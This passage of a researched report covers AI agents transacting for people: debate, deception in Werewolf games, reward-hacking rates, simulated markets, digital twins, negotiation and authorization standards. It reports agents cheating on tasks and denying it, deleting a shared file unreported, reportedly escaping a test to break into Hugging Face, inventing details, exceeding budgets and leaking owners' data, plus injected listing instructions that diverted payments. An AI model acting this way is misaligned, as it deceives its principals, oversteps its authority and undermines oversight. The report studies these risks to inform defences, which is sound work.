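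*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated, so that the three agents count as three voters, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together, so that they count as one. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that spent the same number of rounds reflecting alone. Debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over the initial vote for two of the three models, and the result for the third was inconclusive. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after private reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

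If three agents exchange messages and then all tell a clinic that a supplier is approved, their agreement is worth roughly as much as one agent's opinion. The clinic would learn more by asking each agent separately before they communicate and comparing the answers.

### Agents that lie to win

The saboteur in the debate study lied because the researchers told it to. An agent may also deceive because its role makes deception the best way to succeed. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) studies this using Werewolf, an eight-player party game. Two players are secretly werewolves, who remove one player each night. Among the other six, the Seer can learn one player's role each night and the Doctor can protect one player. Each day, everyone debates and votes on whom to exile. The werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

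The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The rules heavily favour the werewolves, who would win about 77% of games if nobody had a special role and the players drew lots each day to decide whom to exile. The 70% win rate therefore does not show that the agents were skilled liars. It suggests that the honest players gained little from their debates, even with a Seer and a Doctor on their side.

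The study also directly measured how well agents detected deception. Each agent privately labelled its own statements as honest or deceptive, and the other players judged them. These judgements matched the speaker's label 52% of the time. Speakers labelled about 69% of statements as deceptive, so a player who judged every statement deceptive would have been more accurate. On average, villagers were more suspicious of the Seer, their most useful ally, than of the werewolves.

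The labels are questionable because villagers, who had no reason to lie, marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, against 76% for werewolves. The paper also does not name the model it tested, and it gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another. The agents appear to have been poor at spotting liars, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Encouragingly, suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the course of a game, while suspicion of the villagers stayed flat. Repeated dealings may expose a dishonest counterparty that a single dealing would not.

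### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

Reward hacking is more troubling than a werewolf's lies, which the rules of the game require, because the agent's instructions do not call for it. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

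| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Several models that anyone can download and run also did badly, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

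The clinic can use this table to choose a model for its own agent. The table is much less useful for judging the comparison service, because the clinic cannot see which model the service runs, and nothing on a standard A2A agent card reveals it. Even knowing the model's developer would help little, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. An operator can also switch to a cheaper model overnight and keep the same name, credential and card.

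Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

A short clean record rules out the worst agents but barely separates the mediocre from the good. An agent that cheated in 62.8% of its dealings would have about one chance in 20,000 of completing ten honestly. An agent that cheated in 8% of them would complete ten honestly 43% of the time, compared with 92% for one that cheated in 0.8%. A clean record is also useful only if the clinic would notice any cheating, which is doubtful when the cheating consists of making unfinished work look finished.

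These rates depend on the task and the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and inspected all 1,518 attempts. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. An explicit list of forbidden behaviour, with a threat of automatic failure, reduced this to 8.5%. Four models cheated more often after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. An operator can easily add such a warning, but a counterparty cannot tell whether the operator has done so.

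Cheating can also harm people unconnected to the task. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### How cheating spreads

An agent that rarely cheats on its own may start cheating after it sees another agent cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions stated that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

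After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that had seen it still cheated. The effect also carried over when agents moved to a different problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

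A company that runs a team of agents should therefore remove rejected work from the shared record, not just mark it as rejected. The danger is probably smaller between companies, which seldom show each other their unfinished work. It would grow if several companies' agents worked in a shared folder, or if a marketplace published examples of successful bids.

### A simulated market

Trade between agents combines several of these weaknesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial market in which Microsoft researchers studied buying and selling. Assistant agents acted for customers who wanted particular dishes or building work, along with features such as parking or live music. Service agents acted for invented restaurants and contractors. An assistant could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and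 300 businesses.

The researchers scored each purchase by its benefit to the customer:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the value to the customer of having the need met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. If the dinner a customer wants costs $20 on average, its value to them is set at $40. A suitable dinner for $18 then scores 22, while a $15 dinner at a restaurant without the required parking scores −15.

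The best models achieved close to the highest possible total benefit for customers when they were given the three most suitable businesses directly. They did worse when they had to search, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

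In another experiment, some businesses put false material in their descriptions, including invented awards, made-up reviews, health scares about competitors and injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected. Injected instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the buyer was GPT-4o or either of two small open models. The two small models also paid dishonest businesses more when the descriptions only made false claims about awards or customers. As in Louck's tests of false listings, the outcome depended mainly on the buyer's model.

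The most general weakness, which stronger models shared, was a preference for the first offer to arrive. Across models and markets, assistants accepted the first of three offers in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never the third. Even GPT-4.1, the most balanced model, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time in the contractor market. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to make a sale.

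Sellers can benefit from this without lying. A shop with poor printers and a fast server would beat a better shop that took a few seconds longer to reply, and both would soon have more reason to invest in speed than in printers. A buyer's operator could probably prevent much of the harm with ordinary software that collects offers for a fixed period and shows them to the model together, in random order.

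### Prices that rise without an agreement

A group of agents can harm outsiders even when none of them is malicious, hijacked, deceptive or mistaken. Suppose two retailers each use an agent to price the same printer and instruct it to maximise long-term profit. Whenever one agent cuts its price from $390 to $370, the other matches it within a minute, so the cut wins no customers and costs both shops $20 a sale. If both agents favour whatever has earned the most in the past, they may stop cutting prices and leave the printer at $390.

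Economists call this tacit collusion. The agents have exchanged no messages and made no promises, and each has followed a lawful-sounding instruction. The clinic pays the difference, though it took no part in the two pricing agents' dealings. As with "plan", Reid and colleagues use "colluding" only to describe a pattern of behaviour. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs of agents colluded, including a 2024 study of language models by Gonczarowski, Shorrer and Fish, but their own market experiments did not test for collusion.

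Inspecting either agent alone would probably reveal nothing wrong. High prices are weak evidence, because a shortage of printers would also raise both shops' prices. An investigator would need to see how each agent responds to the other's price changes over time, which a single buyer can rarely do.

### From simulations to real dealings

Laboratory attacks tend to succeed more often than those agents meet by chance. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) took injected instructions from real web pages and tested them on a range of models. The instructions worked in 4.2% of 1,200 trials on small models and in 0.6% of 800 trials on closed commercial ones. Louck's purpose-built false listings succeeded almost every time on the most susceptible models. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap, and the tailoring of Louck's attack presumably explains much of the rest.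 Even a 0.6% success rate matters at scale, because an agent that read a thousand such pages would follow the injected instructions about six times.

The market experiments could understate or overstate the problem. Bansal and colleagues used invented businesses and a market in which nobody learned from earlier dealings. In a real market, sellers would discover which false claims work on which buyers and refine them, while buyers would complain, demand refunds and stop using services that had cheated them.

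Most of the experiments also deprived agents of evidence they would have in practice. The Werewolf players had no documents, and the debating agents could not look up the answer. The clinic's agent can compare a quoted price with the manufacturer's website, and the office manager can see whether the right printer has arrived. The results are most relevant where an agent has no evidence except what other agents tell it, such as a claim that twenty shops were checked or that somebody else has already approved the supplier.

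## Impersonal service and the personal agent proposed to remedy it

An agent that has a proven identity and an honest developer, and makes no mistakes, can still serve its user badly. Suppose the clinic's office manager and one of its dentists each tell a food-ordering agent to get them lunch for under $15. The agent orders the best-rated dish nearby, a lamb curry, for both. The dentist is delighted, but the office manager dislikes lamb and did not think to mention it. The agent followed both instructions, and both orders would pass a test of price, delivery and accuracy.

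The lunch order expands on the food-ordering case that Wu and colleagues use to illustrate impersonal service. How much an unstated wish matters depends on what the instruction leaves open. A service that treats every user the same can fill an order for a specific printer well. But a request for a hotel near the airport leaves out the price and comfort level, and specifying these for each booking uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

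### The agent carrier

The agent carrier, ColorEcosystem's remedy for impersonal service, would work in four steps:

1. The user picks services from the agent store and adds them to the carrier, much as people install apps on a phone.
2. The user authorises the carrier to use some personal data, such as past activity, search records from certain apps and stated preferences.
3. A "digital twin", a model of the user's preferences based on that data, adapts each request. For the office manager's lunch, it would rule out lamb before the food-ordering service acted.
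4. The twin exchanges messages with other people's twins on the user's behalf.

Eventually the twin would also help choose the services. Until then, the store would recommend them based on behaviour such as clicks, as shopping sites do now. The blueprint does not explain the hardest part, which is how a twin would infer a person's preferences, such as a dislike of lamb, from their search history.

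### A dinner invitation between two twins

Wu and colleagues illustrate the carrier with a dinner invitation from Alice to Bob.

| Step | Personal data used | What the other person's side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks her twin to invite Bob | Her request | Nothing yet |
| Her twin looks for a conflict and finds none | Her schedule | Nothing yet |
| Her twin sends the invitation to Bob's twin | The proposed time | That Alice wants to meet and is probably free then |
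| Bob's twin finds a meeting at the same time | His schedule | Nothing |
| Bob's twin gives him the invitation and warns him of the conflict | The invitation and the meeting | Nothing, until Bob or his twin replies |

The example stops before the reply, which is where Bob's privacy is most at risk. His twin could answer that he is busy, that he has a meeting until nine, or that he is seeing a divorce lawyer until nine. The fuller answers make it easier to find another time but tell Alice more. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a test of privacy among agents that serve different people, requires that an agent reveal no more than its user has authorised, even if revealing more would help with the shared task. Under the blueprint, Bob authorises his twin to use his data, but Wu and colleagues do not say how he would control which parts it may pass on.

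The dinner is also an easy case, because Bob's twin needs only his calendar to find a clash between two appointments. It would need to know much more about him to judge whether he would enjoy the restaurant, or would rather move the meeting than miss the dinner.

### Tests of inferred preferences

Early tests gave the model a description of the user. *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (2025) used 1,083 cases to test how well models choose the tool a user prefers when several would work, and how well they fill in details missing from the request.

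In *UserToolBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by hiding the user's description from the tested models. They built ten user profiles from anonymised records of real interactions. A model given the profile produced a reference decision for each request, which people checked. The tested models received only the user's earlier interactions, the new request and the available tools. One score counted any valid way of completing the task, while a stricter one required the same tools and details as the reference.

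| Model | Completed the task | Matched the reference for this user |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 69.7% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.6% | 42.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.8% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 64.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.0% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.7% | 32.0% |

The gap between the two columns roughly measures impersonal service, but it probably overstates the problem. Most requests had only one reference decision, and a different decision might have suited the user equally well. Many mismatches also had little to do with taste. Among seven models that Yin and colleagues examined more closely, 41% to 54% of failures involved breaking one of the user's constraints, and over 80% involved missing or wrongly ordered steps.

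A longer user history did not reliably improve accuracy. Qwen 3.6 Plus matched the reference in 46% of cases in the first third of a user's history but only 29% in the last third, while Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 30% to 45%. In a smaller test in which users changed their minds, GLM-5 was right 49% of the time and GPT-5.4 30%, so an agent might well still choose a meat dish for a user who gave up meat last month.

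A carrier also has to apply what it learns from one service to others the user has never tried. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this. Someone who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car would probably want an economy flight, even if they have never said so. Five models received a user's full history and a request with the relevant detail missing. Their average score, which penalises both missing and wrong details, was 49 out of 100 when the detail appeared repeatedly in the history, 39 when it appeared once, and 18 when the model had to infer it from the user's choices in other services.

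Yoon and colleagues raised these scores to 78, 72 and 32 by storing a short written hypothesis about each user, such as a preference for low prices. After every session, a model proposed a revision and a check compared it with the user's full history. In a comparison on three of the models, repeated rewriting with the check scored 58, rewriting without it scored 13, and using the full history alone scored 30. The method still did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of purchase, and the test covered only five simple preferences, held by artificial users assembled from existing dialogues.

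### How closely a twin resembles its owner

A detailed record of a person may add surprisingly little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared each person's answers with their twin's in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. An accuracy of 1 means the answers are identical, and a twin that is one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

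| Basis for the predicted answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from the full record were no more accurate than twins built from the 14 demographic facts, to within the margin of error. They were better at ranking people, for example by how much they worry about privacy, but the correlation was only 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Changing the model and its settings raised the correlation to 0.23 at best. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins had some of the uniformity they were meant to remedy. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes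 and more education, so a carrier built this way might serve poorer users worse.

These were mostly questions about attitudes and intentions, and the twins had no record of everyday purchases. A twin that had seen forty of the office manager's lunch orders would have much better evidence about what to order. Peng and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against letting a twin guess its owner's views on something new than against letting it order lunch.

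### When one side has the better agent

A twin that bargains for its owner must also bargain well. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and they could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds. The researchers used deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, as the baseline, then replaced one copy with a weaker model.

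Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline. Sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a loss of earnings, but the percentages refer to the sale price, so the loss of profit would be larger. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property presumably dominates the result, and a 2% overpayment is nearly $30,000. The models are now old, and today's weak agents may bargain better than those tested, but their ability relative to the other side's agent is what matters to the person they represent.

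Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) repeated the comparison with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them in four parallel markets, only one of which would lead to real exchanges. In two markets, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The market with real exchanges used only Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

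For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

The people with the weaker agent mostly did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey cannot rule out that some noticed a difference. Ordinary customers would find it harder to notice, because participants saw their results from all four markets side by side, while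 a customer with one agent sees only one price and cannot know what a better agent would have paid.

Skill at giving instructions may be another source of inequality. *Agentic Interactions* found that people differ considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what they want. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain hard, though this is only one kind of instruction. Anthropic also sells both models and gains if customers believe the more expensive one pays for itself, but Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage when they tested other companies' models.

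*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies suggested by other researchers: a basic standard of agent for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability might work between people who trade second-hand bicycles. It would help the clinic less, because a large retailer has little reason to use a weaker agent for small customers. The paper argues that personal agents could also reduce inequality by weakening online platforms' power over their users.

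### What a twin gives away

Personal data can harm its owner during a negotiation. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Some then accepted more than the listed retail price because the seller had raised its offer towards the budget. Generous budgets also made agents bargain less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. An agent that knows its owner can afford $600 may therefore get a worse deal on a $400 printer than one told only to spend less than $400.

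Agents also disclose personal facts about their owners without being asked. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents on Moltbook with their owners' posts on Twitter. It found that 34.6% of the agents had published at least one private detail about their owner that was missing from the agent's public profile. Most of these details concerned work, but some posts described illnesses or debts. A language model identified the disclosures, and a human check found that 12% of its confident judgements were wrong. Some owners may have wanted the details published, and some agents may have invented them.

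The study also found that agents that resembled their owners more closely in topics, values, mood and style were more likely to disclose something, but a typical difference in resemblance (one standard deviation) raised the probability by only 1.3 percentage points. The agents' access to private files and conversations may matter more than how closely they imitate their owners. If so, a carrier could reduce exposure by giving each service only the data it needs, so that the food-ordering service received data about the lamb but not about the divorce lawyer.

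Limiting what an agent writes is not enough, because its actions also reveal information about its user. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that browse websites. An agent that opens the help page for one subscription plan reveals which plan its user has, without stating it anywhere. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with such leaks, the agent told its user that it had disclosed no personal details. The agents were more careful with some subjects. In 88.1% of sessions that involved a health provider, they entered details by hand to avoid revealing the user's provider.

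The operator of a twin also gets a profile of its owner from the twin's data. Yoon and colleagues warn that an operator could use inferred preferences to steer people's choices instead of just completing their requests. They recommend showing people the written hypothesis so that users can correct it. One short text is easier to show and correct than years of search records, but users still cannot see how the operator uses it.

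### Commitments the owner did not want

In Project Deal, agents closed deals without asking the people they represented, which Anthropic says is not how anyone should deploy them. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase matched his taste almost perfectly, but the agent did not account for his having no use for a second one. A list of his possessions would have prevented this mistake, whereas a better model of his preferences could have made it more likely.

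Another agent arranged for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog. While doing so, it invented details about moving into a new home, as though it were a person chatting online. Both employees were happy to keep the appointment. But if the agent had invented details about the condition of a bicycle for sale, the buyer would have had a reasonable complaint against the owner, even though the owner never made the claim.

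Even an explicit limit may fail if only the model enforces it. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, and the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did so in 1.7%. A payment system that refused any amount above the limit would have stopped these purchases, but not the snowboard purchase, which was within budget.

Bob's twin avoids the problem because it reports the invitation and leaves the decision to him. But twins that asked about everything would save their owners little time, and the models Yin and colleagues tested were poor at judging when to ask. When a request lacked information, the best model correctly chose between asking for it and inferring it only 42% of the time. A safer design would take part of that judgement away from the model, for instance by requiring the owner's approval for any purchase that can't be returned.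 The counterparty would then need a way to check the limits on the twin's authority, and the law would have to settle who is responsible when a twin exceeds them.

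## Proof of identity and delegated authority

Northside Office Supplies receives an order for a $389 printer from an agent that apparently acts for a dental clinic. Before shipping the printer, Northside needs to know who runs the agent and whether the clinic allowed the purchase. It needs separate proof of each, because the clinic's own agent may have no authority to spend money, and a thief may present an authorization that the clinic gave to someone else.

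### One request from start to finish

Most of the technology for both proofs already exists. Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how the pieces could fit together. They wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Applied to the printer, the design would work roughly like this:

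1. The operator starts a copy of the shopping agent. An issuer checks evidence about that copy, such as what software it is and which server it runs on. If the issuer is also to vouch for the operator as a company, it has to check the company separately, for example in a business register.
2. The issuer signs a credential that links the copy's identifier to its public key until a set time. The agent keeps the matching private key.
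3. The office manager signs in to an authorisation server that Northside trusts and approves one printer for up to $400. The server gives the agent an access token, a permission that states which agent may use it, for whom the agent acts, which service may accept it, what it allows and when it expires.
4. The agent writes the order and signs it with its private key. The signature covers both the order and the token, so nobody can change the order or attach the token to a different one.
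5. Northside checks everything. If all the checks pass, it ships the printer and sends the office manager a receipt.

Northside's part takes a computer a fraction of a second, but it involves several separate checks.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Signature | Someone changed the delivery address after the agent signed the order |
| Issuer | Northside has no reason to trust whoever issued the credential |
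| Recipient | The office manager approved a purchase from a different shop |
| Permission | The order comes to $430, or is for a laptop |
| Expiry | The approval ended at 5 p.m. yesterday |
| Revocation | The clinic cancelled the agent's authority an hour ago |
| Northside's own limits | A new customer wants forty printers sent to a storage unit |

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, groups such checks under three questions: who sent the request, what the person allowed, and whether the request stays within the service's own limits. Loosemore also wants the receipt to go to the person as well as the agent, so that the person can notice and challenge a purchase they did not want.

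The agent's signature in step 4 makes a stolen token much less useful. Many agents instead carry a static key or a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future* that people often leave such secrets unprotected in configuration files and logs, the same weakness that let Louck take over an agent on CoralOS. If Northside requires a fresh signature with every order, a thief needs the private key as well as the token. A thief who copies a complete signed order could still try to send it again, so each order also needs a unique number that Northside accepts only once.

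Common practice is far from this design. NIST reports that people routinely give agents their own usernames and passwords. If the office manager did this, Northside's records would show that she placed the order herself, and nobody could later tell which purchases were hers and which were the agent's. Companies can forbid their own staff to share passwords with agents, but a shop has little or no control over the agents its customers use. NIST therefore expects consumers to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy to use.

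### Software, running copy, operator and principal

An order involves at least four identities, and proof of one does not establish the others.

| Identity | In the printer purchase | Why Northside might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The shopping agent's name and version | To refuse a version with a known flaw |
| Running copy | The copy that started at 9:12 this morning | To block one faulty copy without blocking the rest |
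| Operator | The company that runs it | To have someone to contact about abuse |
| Principal | The dental clinic | To know who owes $389 |

Engineers have often failed to distinguish a program from a running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that this came up at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. OAuth, the standard for issuing access tokens, uses client identifiers, and people had not been precise about whether these referred to a program or to one copy of it. The difference mattered less when a program behaved the same way everywhere. But two copies of an agent may have different instructions, memories and principals, and only one of them may have read a malicious web page.

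Agents that start other agents make the problem worse. The IETF's notes from a July 2026 meeting describe sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the parent. If one of five sub-agents orders the wrong printer, Northside cannot tell which one did it and can only block all five. One participant asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires a private key. The parent would have to share the key too, or sign for them, and either would defeat much of the purpose of requiring a key.

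How long an agent's identity should last is also unsettled. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST has asked whether agents should have persistent identities or ones tied to particular tasks. With persistent identities, Northside could recognise an agent that had cheated it before, but it could also track an agent's customer across purchases.

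### What each standard supplies

No single standard proves all four identities and the permission. Four groups of standards each cover part of it.

| Standard | What it mainly establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator or product sent a web request | For whom the agent acts, and with what authority |
| WIMSE workload identifiers | Which running program sent a message | Whether the principal approved the action |
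| OAuth access tokens | What an agent may do, and for whom | Whether the agent uses the permission well |
| Decentralised credentials | Any fact that an issuer is willing to sign | Whether the receiver should trust that issuer |

Web Bot Auth replaces the user-agent string, which any program can copy, with a signature. The IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the formation of the working group, lists protection against impersonation among the group's purposes. An operator publishes its public keys at a standard location on its own website, and its agents sign each request and include a pointer to that location. The attackers at Cequence's marketplace used the name of a consumer agent. If that agent had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have rejected unsigned requests made under its name without turning away any real customers.

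Finding a public key on a website does not prove that the website's owner controls it. Anyone can host anyone else's public key on their own website, as Jonathan Hoyland warned in IETF minutes from November 2025 (IETF, 2025), although someone who copies a key cannot sign with it. Operators may also want to publish more than a key. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The operator writes this file itself, so the file has the same weakness as an A2A agent card.

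WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF group that works on identities for running programs, which engineers call workloads. A WIMSE identifier combines a program's name with the name of its trust domain, the set of systems under one administration. Two programs can prove their identities when they open a connection, but large websites often route traffic through intermediate servers. These servers end one connection and start another, so the proof is lost. WIMSE therefore also lets a program sign each message, so that the proof stays with the message.

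OAuth handles delegation. It is the standard behind the screens where people let one service use their account at another without sharing a password. In the design by Kasselman and colleagues, an access token contains the agent's identifier and, if the agent acts for a person or organisation, theirs too. A purchase record can then identify both the clinic and the agent that placed the order for it. Older OAuth permissions were often too broad for shopping, for instance allowing any purchase on an account. NIST points to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can express finer limits, such as one printer for up to $400.

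Decentralised credentials are signed statements that can be used even when the issuer and the receiver belong to different systems. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, hosts a group on these credentials. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) describe a demonstration of a scheme that adds identity, delegation and accountability to MCP. At the same meeting, the group banned bots from its mailing list.

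### How payment schemes record consent

A payment needs a lasting record of consent because the clinic, the shop and the bank may disagree weeks later about what the clinic approved. Loosemore finds that early schemes combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record.

Google's AP2, one of the systems Louck examined, focuses on signed documents for the request, the basket and the payment. For the clinic, these might be "one printer under $400", "one printer at $389, delivered Friday" and "pay Northside $389". If Northside later charges $489, the payment document shows the overcharge. If the agent bought a label maker, the basket will not match the request, and the agent is probably at fault. The record is weaker if the office manager was away when the agent chose the printer, because she could approve only the limits, not the specific printer.

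The card networks Mastercard and Visa can replace a card number with a token, a stand-in number that works only under set conditions, so an agent never has to hold the real number. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. The cardholder authorises an agent to complete purchases, and the shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the transaction. Visa, with Intelligent Commerce, and the payment company Stripe, with a wallet, introduced equivalent infrastructure over the same period.

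The label helps a bank investigate by showing that an agent bought the printer, but the bank also needs to know what the cardholder asked for. A signed instruction and a restricted card therefore work best together. Neither helps if flawed software like that Louck found sends the money to the wrong account.

Loosemore doubts that the approach will transfer easily from payments to benefits, health or housing. A computer can compare a payment's amount, recipient and date with a limit, but an instruction such as "Get the landlord to fix the damp" has none of these to compare.

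### Authority that narrows along a chain

The clinic's purchase involves more than one grant of authority, since the shopping agent delegates the payment to a payment agent. Each grant must lie within the one before it:

*A*(*k*) ⊆ *A*(*k*−1)

Here *A*(*k*) is the set of actions the *k*th grant allows, and ⊆ means that every action in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

| Grant | Who receives it | What it allows |
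|---|---|---|
| *A*(0) | The office manager | Office equipment, up to $2,000 a month |
| *A*(1) | The shopping agent | One printer, up to $400, by 5 p.m. today |
| *A*(2) | The payment agent | $389 to Northside for this order, within 15 minutes |

A payment of $450 would break the rule, and so would a payment of $389 tomorrow, because the shopping agent could not have made either itself. If every link follows the rule, the last grant cannot permit anything that the first did not, however long the chain is.

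The rule does not limit the total when one agent makes several grants. The shopping agent could give two payment agents permission to spend $400 each. Each grant is within the shopping agent's own limit, but together they allow $800. Someone has to keep a running total, or the shopping agent has to divide its limit between the payment agents.

Software has to enforce limits on delegated authority, because a model may not. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent without permission to do something can ask an agent with permission to do it. The second agent tends to treat the request as legitimate, since developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at every delegation and checking it again at every sensitive action. With OAuth, an agent can exchange its token at the authorisation server for a new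 one to use in the next step, and the server can refuse to issue a token with broader permissions.

Passing on a user's authority is easier within one company than between several. One standard, transaction tokens, carries that authority through a chain of services, but so far only within a single trust domain. Two companies must also agree on what each permission covers. If one firm counts furniture as "office equipment" and the other does not, neither can tell whether permission to buy desks falls within permission to buy office equipment.

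### A limit that changes during a negotiation

Authority can also change after an agent receives it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent negotiates for server hardware over several days. The buyer authorises up to $20,000, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

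The agent's $20,000 permission was within the buyer's authority on the first day but exceeded it after the correction, which violated the narrowing rule. A chain of grants therefore has to satisfy the rule when the agent acts, not just when it receives the permission.

How long the damage can last depends on when the permission expires. Suppose the agent receives its permission at 9:00 on Monday, the buyer corrects the limit at 11:05 on Tuesday, and the agent accepts a price of $14,000 at 15:00 on Wednesday.

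| | Permission valid for 72 hours | Permission valid for 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions needed for three days | 1 | 288 |
| Last moment the $20,000 limit works | 9:00 on Thursday | 11:15 on Tuesday |
| Wednesday's $14,000 deal | Goes through | Fails |
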